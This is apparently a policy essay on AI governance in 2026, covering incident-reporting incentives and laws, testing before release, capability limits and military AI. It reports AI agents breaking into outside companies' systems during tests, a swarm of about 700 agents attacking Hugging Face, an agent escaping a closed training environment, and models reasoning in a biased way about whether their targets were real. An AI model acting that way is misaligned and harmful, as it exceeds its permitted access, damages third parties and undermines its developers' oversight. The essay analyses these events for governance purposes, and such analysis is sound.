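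Some of the burden also fell on companies that had disclosed nothing. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. Disclosure can also bring credit, and Anthropic publicly commended OpenAI for its report. A company that admits its model broke into a real business also advertises what the model can do. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic's own announcement was a worry or marketing.

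The 2026 cases don't show whether a developer would make the report that would hurt it most, which is that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell. Such a report could delay the product by months and reveal to rivals how capable it is.

The claim that others get most of the benefit fits the evidence better. OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its records within two days, and by the end of July Irregular had warned its other customers. One disclosure reached much of the American industry in about ten days. OpenAI also got some of the benefit, because Irregular's faulty set-up had affected OpenAI's own models. Companies that share contractors have a selfish reason to warn one another, but that reason doesn't apply to warning outsiders, such as a hospital in Accra.

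Outsiders can more easily discover an unreported danger when it shows up outside the company. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May, and had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation then looked for similar activity on its own sites and found some. Journalists exposed the Meta and Google cases. All these outsiders had traces or sources to work from. An alarming test result that stays inside a laboratory leaves no such traces, and nobody knows how many of these results companies have withheld.

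Voluntary reporting partly worked in 2026, but it was slow and patchy, and it often began only after someone outside the company acted. The quick reports were also less reliable. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as people intend. In September, after a fuller study, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. Reporting rules therefore need to allow an early, incomplete notice followed by corrections.

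### What companies must report, and to whom

The EU has the strictest reporting duty. Under the AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for an initial report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers then send updates.

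Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If the company expected to pay the maximum whenever regulators discovered an unreported incident, it would have reason to spend up to €15 million to avoid even a 1% chance of discovery.

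The EU's AI Act requires American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe to report to Brussels, so information does cross borders. The Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements, but it does not oblige the Commission to warn Australia or Ghana.

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reported that an official from the office said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The threshold is evidently too high for early warning, since it leaves out an event that harmed another company but injured nobody.

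The California law is more useful for models that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the text reproduced by CounselStack names no foreign recipient. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, but those reports also go to the state.

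Chinese rules require fast reporting to the government but limit what can be shared abroad. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a major cybersecurity incident to the authorities. These rules were not written for frontier AI, so a worrying test result with no incident could fall outside them. Separate rules from 2021 require companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their network products within two days. They also forbid sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a laboratory in Hangzhou found the flaw in the hospital program, it could therefore tell the American maker but not the health ministry in Accra.

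The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria include what happened, who suffered harm and which system was involved. Governments that use it can compare their records more easily. But the framework is voluntary and does not require governments to share their records with each other.

### What incident statistics count

The OECD's incident monitor is the best-known public record of AI harm, but it works from news articles and doesn't receive confidential reports from companies. It uses software to group articles about the same event and label each group an "incident" if AI has caused harm, or a "hazard" if it plausibly could.

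The OECD's entries on the 2026 cases show how rough this process is. It has at least two entries for a single break-in by Meta's model. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists harm to property and disruption of operations, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) lists no damage.

The OECD also applies the labels "incident" and "hazard" loosely. Its *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) classifies a flaw in Google's voice assistant as an incident, although the entry describes demonstrations and a repair rather than an actual victim. OECD's *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization* is a hazard entry about President Xi's instruction to the Chinese army to use more AI.

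The number of records rose roughly twentyfold, from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but harm may have grown much less. For example, if harmful events tripled, the press covered three times as large a share of them, and the monitor created 2.2 entries per event instead of one, the count would rise about 20 times (3 × 3 × 2.2). These three multipliers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Harm has very probably increased, because far more people use AI, but the monitor can't show by how much.

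The monitor also misses events that nobody publishes. Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 could not have appeared in it before September. The count may therefore rise suddenly because companies have become more open, or be low only because they have kept quiet.

### What governments did when reporting was costly

Governments have a mixed record of reporting nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, even though treaties require it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. French experts traced it to the southern Urals, and a later international study identified Russia's Mayak nuclear plant as the likely source. Russia denied any accident, and no country ever admitted to the release. The amounts reaching the rest of Europe were harmless, so the nuclear convention may not have required a report even if Russia was responsible. But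 the episode shows how long a state can keep denying an accident despite physical evidence, and problems with AI would seldom leave such evidence.

Japan promptly reported the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which it could hardly have hidden. Weeks later, South Korea complained that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea.

China took about three months to tell WHO about the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, though the rules of the time did not require it to report the outbreak. The current rules, in force since 2007, were partly a response. At the end of 2019, WHO learned of the first known Covid-19 cases from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for details on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, although the rules require a reply within 24 hours. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January without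 official permission, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day.

In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and the government told WHO at once. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, and South African officials complained that the world was punishing them for good science. WHO had advised against such restrictions but could not stop them.

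A government told about a frontier model's hacking ability would be tempted to use it before warning anyone. The closest precedent involving software flaws is that of the US National Security Agency, which reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying for more than five years before it told Microsoft in early 2017, after losing control of its tools. In May that year, criminals used the flaw in an attack that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

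Neither the nuclear convention nor the health rules impose fines on states that fail to report. States have reported fastest when others would soon find out anyway, though South Africa is an honourable exception. An AI treaty that copied the duty to report but included no means of outside detection would probably get similar results.

### Making reports cheaper and silence riskier

In terms of the formula, confidential reporting lowers C, compensation raises B, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators raise q.

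Aviation has the best-tested system for confidential reporting. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. After the crash, the US government set up a reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

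A similar system would suit faults like Irregular's, which affected several companies at once. If one of them had filed a confidential report on the January break-in soon afterwards, the others could have checked their own tests before April. But somebody would first have had to notice the break-in. Anonymity would be harder to maintain than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Anyone in the field could guess which company had written about a swarm of 1,200 agents. A promise not to punish companies that report promptly would therefore matter more than removing names, but that promise should not excuse a company from telling its victims.

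Whistleblowers help when a company knows about a danger and doesn't report it. An employee could have warned Australia at least 29 days before OpenAI did. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report serious dangers, and the AI Office has launched a channel for tips, according to Fortune (2026). But SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people in the company. It doesn't list foreign governments, so an engineer in San Francisco who called the Australian government might not be protected. Countries could fix this by agreeing that each would accept such reports and pass urgent ones on.

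Outside evaluators can look for problems that employees have missed, but the company usually decides what they see. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, investigated the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI limited the investigation to an 18-day period, which began after it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Anthropic gave METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own cases. For an initial eight weeks, METR may see records from outside the period of the break-ins, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

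Outside review has already helped uncover one incident, as Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing records for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. To provide warnings, though, evaluators would need permanent access and the right to alert governments without the company's consent. Otherwise, a company could restrict them just when they found something important.

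Compensation makes most sense for countries that, like South Africa, lose trade or tourists because they reported a danger. The payment has to come quickly and depend on the report itself. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme paid out for Covid-19 only in April 2020, after deaths and the spread of the disease had passed set levels, too late to reward an early warning.

Money would do less to encourage reports of AI dangers, because most early reports would come from the United States and China. Both can afford the direct costs, but they fear losing a technical lead or a secret. It would be more useful for other governments to promise not to ban all of a company's models because it reported a danger in one. Compensation could still help a poorer country that discovers an AI-assisted attack on its systems and fears that investors will leave if it reports the attack.

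### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

These remedies need governments to cooperate, and some analysts doubt they will until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that countries that want growth resist rules, and that military rivals can't trust each other to keep limits. Countries may therefore be able to agree quickly only when they stand to lose more from inaction than from coordination. The researchers studied three earlier global crises, including the 2007–08 financial crisis, and concluded that crises guarantee neither progress nor good rules.

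Chatham House wants governments to draft treaties and prepare technical tools now rather than wait for a crisis, because crises tend to activate mechanisms that already exist. After Chernobyl, for example, governments could adopt the nuclear notification convention within five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985.

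Relying on a crisis is risky because the first one may be too large to recover from. Nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model the way a country can close a reactor after an accident. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's AI safety bill, told Mission Local that security officials plan for attacks in advance because they respond better that way. Governments may also write poor rules in a panic and aim them at whichever country or company reported first.

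The break-ins of 2026 were a mild version of such a crisis. OpenAI, which had opposed California's stricter bill in 2024, called for SB 53 to be strengthened. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and that Albanese described the Medicare case in a speech at the UN. These are national measures and appeals, and no international duty to report had followed by early December. Governments could react only because they had heard about the break-ins. If companies hide their near misses, governments cannot learn from them and may first discover the problem through a large failure.

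## Putting research and innovation ahead of rapid deployment

Standards and warnings help most before a dangerous model is released. Some governments and experts therefore want developers to understand their systems better before releasing them, and they call this putting research and innovation ahead of rapid deployment. Others at international meetings use similar language for policies that would not slow releases.

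### Three policies that sound alike

One policy is to study and test AI systems before release. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 supports this when the harms could be widespread and hard to reverse. In those cases, Qiao and colleagues write, "dangerous capability evaluations and red teaming should take place before deployment". Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the safety discussions at the UN's Geneva Dialogue, want independent tests for new AI systems in general.

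Another policy is for a country to build up its own research before it buys foreign products. Uribe Terán (2025) reports in *The AI Race*, a South Centre paper, that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "technology rooted in local ecosystems" at the Paris summit in February 2025. Modi also wanted countries to share expertise and develop open-source systems. His proposal is a mild version of the policy because it combines local research with foreign technology.

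The remaining policy favours innovation over regulation. At the same summit, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". This policy tends to speed up releases because companies have fewer checks to pass before deployment.

A declaration that promises to "prioritise research and innovation" would allow three different policies. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi wants a new American model that reads X-rays. If Kenya puts testing first, the hospital waits until evaluators have examined the model. If Kenya puts its own research first, the hospital may wait years while Kenyan researchers build or adapt one. If Kenya puts innovation ahead of regulation, the hospital can buy the model today.

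### The case for testing before release

The argument for testing models before release has three premises: developers' understanding lags behind what their models can do, a release is hard to reverse, and competition pushes companies to release too early.

Amodei supports the first premise by arguing that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for that forecast. The weaker claim that understanding lags has better support, because some developers took weeks or months to notice that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

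The second premise is nearly beyond dispute for open-weight models. A developer that waits can still release a model later, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published. The premise is weaker for closed models, which a developer can withdraw. Even then, customers may have built their businesses on the model, and criminals keep whatever they stole while it was available.

Evidence for the third premise is mixed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when it announced two delays on 30 November, according to a Reuters report cited by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public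 eleven days earlier, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

The argument also depends on developers learning something useful in the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act as agents, so researchers could not have studied those problems in them. Today's models do show these problems, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. A delay without new experiments would achieve very little, so a good rule would set the tests a developer must complete as well as the length of the wait.

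### Outside tests and staged release

The simplest form of this policy is testing by people who don't work for the developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for all frontier development. Embedded evaluators could watch a model's training as well as examine the result, so they might catch a fault months earlier than a team that receives the finished model shortly before launch.

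In a *staged release*, a developer lets a small group use the system first. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists several ways to do this if a model's risks become unacceptable. The company could run the model only in a restricted setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs. For example, if a new model could break into hospital software, the software's makers could be its first trusted users.

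In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a text generator, withholding the full version for nine months because of concerns about malicious use. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and OpenAI describes its approach at the time as outsized caution relative to the system's apparent power. This is a reason not to trust developers' first guesses about danger, although the mistaken delay did little harm.

### Agreed limits on capability

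On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies also agree to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society needs smarter AI but must keep control of its own future.

Under their proposal, companies would agree on a threshold and measure their models against it. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company could go past the threshold only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. The threshold would rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

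Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but companies that can raise their own limit whenever they feel confident are not under much restraint. Still, the proposal would require a developer to show that it had made its model safe enough, whereas at present it can mostly go ahead unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

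OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* as the measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

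### Kaplan's objections to the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return. He welcomes shared measures, but he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning.

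Developers measure loss after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. This second stage can make a model much more capable without changing the loss from the first. Kaplan shows this with OpenAI's own models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

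| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three of Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with scores from 130 to 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss does not show that it is weak.

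A limit on loss could also lead companies to pretrain smaller models and rely on heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Each company currently measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text. Without such a test, a developer could stay within the limit by choosing text that its model predicts badly.

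A limit on perplexity might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with the same first-stage perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, an advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The real slowdown could well be smaller, because companies would put more effort into improvements the limit didn't cover.

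Thresholds based on computing power also have problems. California's SB 53 might miss some of the most capable models in the world because it applies only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later fine-tuning. Most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

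Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would verify the results. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his figures are strong evidence that loss alone is a poor limit. His alternative is also harder to cheat, because a company would have to distort several results while outsiders were checking them. But a small ministry would find it harder to follow than one number, and neither company has explained how its plan would apply to developers in China.

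### Faults that only use reveals

OpenAI has long argued that releasing systems step by step makes them safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because real use reveals threats that laboratory tests miss and gives society time to adapt.

Tests can miss rare faults. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in every 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. After a full release with 100 million conversations a day, the developer would learn about the fault quickly, but the model would give patients dangerous advice roughly 1,000 times on the first day.

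A staged release gives most of the same knowledge while exposing far fewer people to the fault. If 10,000 volunteers each have 30 conversations with the model, the fault will appear three times on average, and the chance of seeing it at least once is about 95%. This only works if someone recognises the bad advice and the volunteers resemble later users. A trial in English in California would reveal little about advice in Swahili, so the trial should include people from the countries where the model will be used.

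OpenAI's argument is weakest for open-weight models, because their developers see little of how people use them. It also depends on progress being gradual enough that experience with one model is a guide to the next. That assumption was easier to defend before 2026. According to Chen, OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. The company now proposes that developers demonstrate safeguards before each large step, so it evidently no longer expects to learn everything from use.

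### The cost of delay

Delay can lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits. Delay probably does the most harm in poorer countries, where a good diagnostic model may be the only help available in a clinic with no radiologists.

How much delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 more lives a month than existing ones, so delaying its release for three months of tests would lead to 3,000 more deaths. If the tests reduce the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, they prevent more deaths than the delay causes only if the disaster would kill more than 300,000 people. A general model that helps people make biological weapons might cause a disaster that large, but a tool that reads X-rays is very unlikely to.

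Qiao and colleagues suggest a suitable division: tests before deployment for the gravest harms, prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and routine oversight for the rest. Most medical and farming tools would then avoid the long wait, and governments would need a separate justification for delaying them.

People also tend to lose less from a delay than the objection implies. A clinic that waits three months for the newest model can use the previous one in the meantime, so its loss is the difference between the two. That difference may be large for a scientist searching for new drugs but small for a nurse who wants a discharge letter translated. For people without electricity or an internet connection, the release date makes no immediate difference. The loss is more serious with open-weight models, because a developer that decides against publishing the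 weights may permanently deny poorer countries a free model.

### Danger inside the laboratory

A rule about public release doesn't cover models that companies use internally. It might even increase the danger, because a company that can't sell a powerful model has a strong incentive to use it for its own research. Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests and training, when no customer was involved.

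Strong evidence supports this objection. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Other governments would not have known the November model existed if Anthropic had kept the figures private, as developers normally do.

The natural response is to count internal use as deployment and require tests before it too. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). It has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company needs the time mainly to protect the model's weights better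 and improve its alignment (quoted in Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

Fourteen days is short. Parekh notes that Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. If the dates on Kaplan's charts roughly mark the end of training, Anthropic finished a new internal model every month or two that autumn. A 14-day wait would only have slowed the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. A 90-day wait would have broken it, because the August model could not have helped with research until November, by which time Anthropic had trained two more.

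Neither wait would make the experiments themselves safe. A model can escape from a badly built test on the first day, so developers also need secure test environments and people to monitor them. Putting research first reduces danger only if developers do the research under these conditions.

### Who can afford to wait

Delaying a release costs a leading company some sales, but it could put a smaller one out of business. Anthropic can postpone a model by six weeks and still have one of the best products in the world. If a start-up in Paris or Bengaluru did the same, its customers might leave and its investors might lose patience. Testing also has fixed costs, which are a bigger burden for a company with 50 staff than for one with 5,000.

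Capability thresholds answer much of this objection. A model that recognises crop diseases would never reach a threshold for cyberattacks, so the start-up that built it would not have to delay its release. Companies behind the frontier can also use the leaders' tests and learn from the faults the leaders have found. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a company's good safety practices to attract the same recruits and customers. He admits that it works best when the careful company is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

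Thresholds help less with developers just behind the frontier. Many of them, particularly in China, attract users by publishing model weights soon after training. Stricter tests for open-weight models are justified, but they would mostly burden the American companies' competitors, who will suspect that this is the purpose. Free tests at public institutes, with a fixed deadline for results, would reduce the burden and make the suspicion less plausible.

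### Fast, steady and ahead of China

American politicians claim that even the leading country can't risk waiting. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that losing the lead would be a "national security threat". Both also spoke of the need for "guardrails", as Chen reports, citing Reuters and Axios.

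The claim is too strong for a single short delay. Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by about seven months, so a six-week pause would use up roughly a fifth of the lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed. But if American companies paused for six weeks with each new model, the lead would be gone after about five models. Chinese developers that copy American models would slow down too, so the lead would last somewhat longer. No simple conclusion follows from the race model about whether a smaller lead would make the world more dangerous.

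Chinese leaders say a country can have both speed and safety in AI. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, President Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that could gallop about 500 kilometres in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. A Xinhua commentary says that making AI trustworthy does not mean shackling it. After Amodei's first essay, a foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hinder good governance.

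The horse metaphor leaves open what a government should do when AI development can't be both fast and steady. Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, so the government accepts some delay. But those checks focus heavily on political and other forbidden content, and they show little about whether China would hold back a model because it was good at hacking.

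The United States and China could each slow down more easily if they could see the other doing so. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. However, the hotline would not let either government check how fast the other's laboratories were advancing.

### Home-grown research or fast adoption

A country with little computing power has to divide limited money between building its own AI and using AI built elsewhere. India has tried to do both. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (then about $1.25 billion) over five years. About 44% of the budget is for computing power and 19% is for a centre that supports Indian models. Only about 7% is for developing applications, so the plan favours research over adoption.

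There are good reasons for that choice. American and Chinese companies have less incentive to build good models for Indian languages with few paying customers. Researchers who train a model also learn how models fail, which helps a government judge foreign ones. And a country with its own systems can fall back on them if a supplier cuts it off.

But India's budget buys little computing power by frontier standards. By late 2025, the mission had arranged access to about 38,000 chips, which researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices. Even if every chip were as powerful as an H100, they would amount to about 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity. Most are also foreign designs, so India still depends on foreign suppliers despite its research at home. A general-purpose model trained on a share of these chips would probably be behind the free Chinese models at release.

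Adoption can bring benefits sooner, and Norway shows that it doesn't depend on frontier research. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, similarly said in Paris that Europe's role was to bring AI to "industry-specific applications". But Norway and the EU have reliable electricity, good schools and enough money to pay for foreign services year after year. A poorer country that adopts quickly may be unable to afford the subscription when the price goes up, or to tell when the product is giving bad advice.

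Scarce research money is probably best spent on work that foreign companies won't do. In India, that means collecting speech and text in neglected languages, adapting open-weight models to them, and testing whether foreign systems are safe for Indian patients and farmers. The underlying general-purpose model is much cheaper to buy or download than to train. By this standard, the IndiaAI budget gives oddly little to safe and trusted AI, about 0.2% of the total, or roughly $2.5 million.

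A smaller country could not afford even India's programme. Malawi, for instance, would gain little from a few hundred chips of its own, but it could collect Chichewa speech and text jointly with Zambia and Mozambique, where people also speak the language.

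## The hard case: military AI

All three proposals are harder to apply to military AI, because a defence ministry that delays a weapon may fear losing a war, while a company that delays a model loses some sales. Under shared standards, armed forces would describe how they test their systems, and under early warning they would admit failures. Rivals could use either kind of information to plan an attack. A leading country loses little by letting others catch up in crop forecasting, but the purpose of its weapons research is to stay ahead of them.

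Most civilian frameworks, including the UN's Global Dialogue and WAICO, leave out military AI. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report explicitly excludes it, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. This made the texts easier to agree on but left a large gap, since the same model can help a bank write software and help an army choose targets. *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* (Li, 2025) reports a similar point from You Guangrong, of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, who said at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum in September 2025 that AI-powered equipment was blurring the line between military and other uses.

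### What speakers said at the Xiangshan Forum

The main complaints about AI in reports of the 2025 forum were unequal capabilities and incompatible standards. Chen Zhimin, vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai, said that different national approaches had led to fragmentation and incompatible standards (Jiang, 2025, *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades*). Chen also argued that the imbalance in capabilities was reducing developing countries' influence over AI standards. Chen was speaking about AI governance in general, but Song Haitao, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, spoke specifically about military AI and wanted countries to govern it through the UN.

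In September 2026, several speakers at a security conference worried that AI leaves governments too little time to decide. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, as saying that new technology was "compressing the strategic timeline". This is a practical problem for Ali because missiles can cross between Pakistan and India in minutes. Jürg Lauber, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that human control over the use of force becomes more pressing as weapons become more autonomous. Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, thought the urgent question was how to build an international order, not who would be most powerful.

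Vladimir Norov, a former Uzbek foreign minister who chairs the Central Asian Artificial Intelligence Association, returned to inequality. He said AI must not become an exclusive club for a few countries and called the technology gap itself a security problem. Guo Xiaobing, an arms control specialist at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, said treaties and inspections are fairly mature for nuclear weapons, but in newer fields such as AI, rules lag behind and compliance is hard to verify. Both speakers' remarks come from Pei (2026), in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper.

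Chinese state media are the main record of both forums, and Reuters is the main outside source. The *PLA Daily* criticises unnamed countries for using technology to seek military dominance and calls China a responsible power. *China Daily*'s coverage of the 2025 forum includes a Pakistani speaker who described China's forces as "inherently non-aggressive". Its two articles also give Song different employers. These reports are better evidence of what the hosts wanted people to hear than of what delegates thought. The concern about decision time is better supported, because Reuters heard it from foreign officials.

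### What governments have agreed

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three non-binding texts. More than 50 countries endorsed the first in 2023 and more than 60 the second in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed the third text, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Pakistan, South Korea, Ukraine and four African countries. The declaration was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

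The 2026 text has 20 principles. Signatories affirm that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they support clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. They also encourage one another to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to hold themselves back while their adversaries carried on.

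The United States and China have found it easiest to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Two months earlier, China had declined to support the second REAIM text, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. China later accepted the principle in a statement with the United States, so its objection was probably to the wording or the forum.

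The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed, demands human control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons and transmit orders. It passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, as RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) notes. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the opponents in an earlier committee vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The resolution covers much more than the Biden–Xi statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this may explain some of the opposition.

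The General Assembly also voted 167 to five to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against, according to a United Nations press release. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats repeated their government's warning about central control of AI. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, under President Biden.

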